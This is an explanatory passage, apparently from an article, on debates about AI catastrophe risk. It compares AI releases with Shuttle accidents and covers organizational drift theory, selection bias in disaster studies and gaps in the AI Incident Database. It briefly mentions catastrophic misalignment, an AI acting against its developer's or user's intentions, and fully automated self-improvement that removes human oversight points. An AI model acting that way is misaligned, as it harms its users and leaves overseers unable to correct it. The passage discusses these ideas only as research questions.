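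After each Shuttle accident, investigators found the cause, NASA made repairs and the surviving orbiters flew again. Barkett and colleagues warn that a severe enough AI failure might be unrecoverable, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it. That would make the AI case worse than the Shuttle's, and no number of successful releases could offset the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that its true probability might be zero, and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. As with the asteroid, a speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention. But unlike the astronomers,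 who knew which measurements they needed, AI researchers do not agree on what evidence would settle the question.

Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. In a later online note, Narayanan argued that people can stay in control as long as they oversee AI development at enough points. Fully automated self-improvement could remove those points, so Narayanan considers it a better target for regulation than a model's computing power. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely such a break is and whether smaller failures would give enough warning of it.

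### The problem with studying only disasters

Barkett and colleagues chose the Challenger accident, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases show how organizations drift towards failure, "not how often" the drift ends in disaster. To measure the frequency, researchers would also need to study organizations that faced the same pressures and had no accident.

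Studying only disasters can exaggerate the danger of deadline pressure. Suppose that 10 of 100 organizations have a disaster, and that all 10 were under pressure to meet deadlines. If 80 of the other 90 were too, the risk among all those under pressure is 10 in 90, or 11 percent, barely above the 10 percent for the whole group. Choosing the Shuttle as the comparison for AI releases has the same problem. Someone who started with Falcon 9 instead might conclude that the way to make a rocket reliable is to fly it early and often.

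Williams and Yampolskiy describe researchers' attempts to combine theories based on disasters with theories based on organizations that avoid them. An organization may run a dangerous system well for years, then slowly depart from its written procedures until an unusual event exposes the weakness. An accident that is inevitable in theory may not matter in practice if it would take longer to happen than the system will be in use. A study of drift therefore has to follow organizations over time, including those that notice the problem and correct it.

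Records of AI failures have their own bias. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. They inferred that, if these examples are representative, most AI incidents are accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, which cover some kinds of failure much more than others. The database may miss faults that companies find and fix quietly, and harms that nobody traces to AI.

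Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for their theory appears only after the failure it predicts. This makes the theory hard to disprove, because a disaster would seem to confirm it, while a safe decade might only mean that the disaster had not happened yet. Some AI companies make concern for safety part of their commercial identity. Barkett and colleagues argue that this concern is not enough if the pressures remain, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

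Barkett and colleagues' test for telling drift from learning looks at what prompts a company to change its policies. It could also draw on what former employees say about the same period. They leave this work to future researchers.
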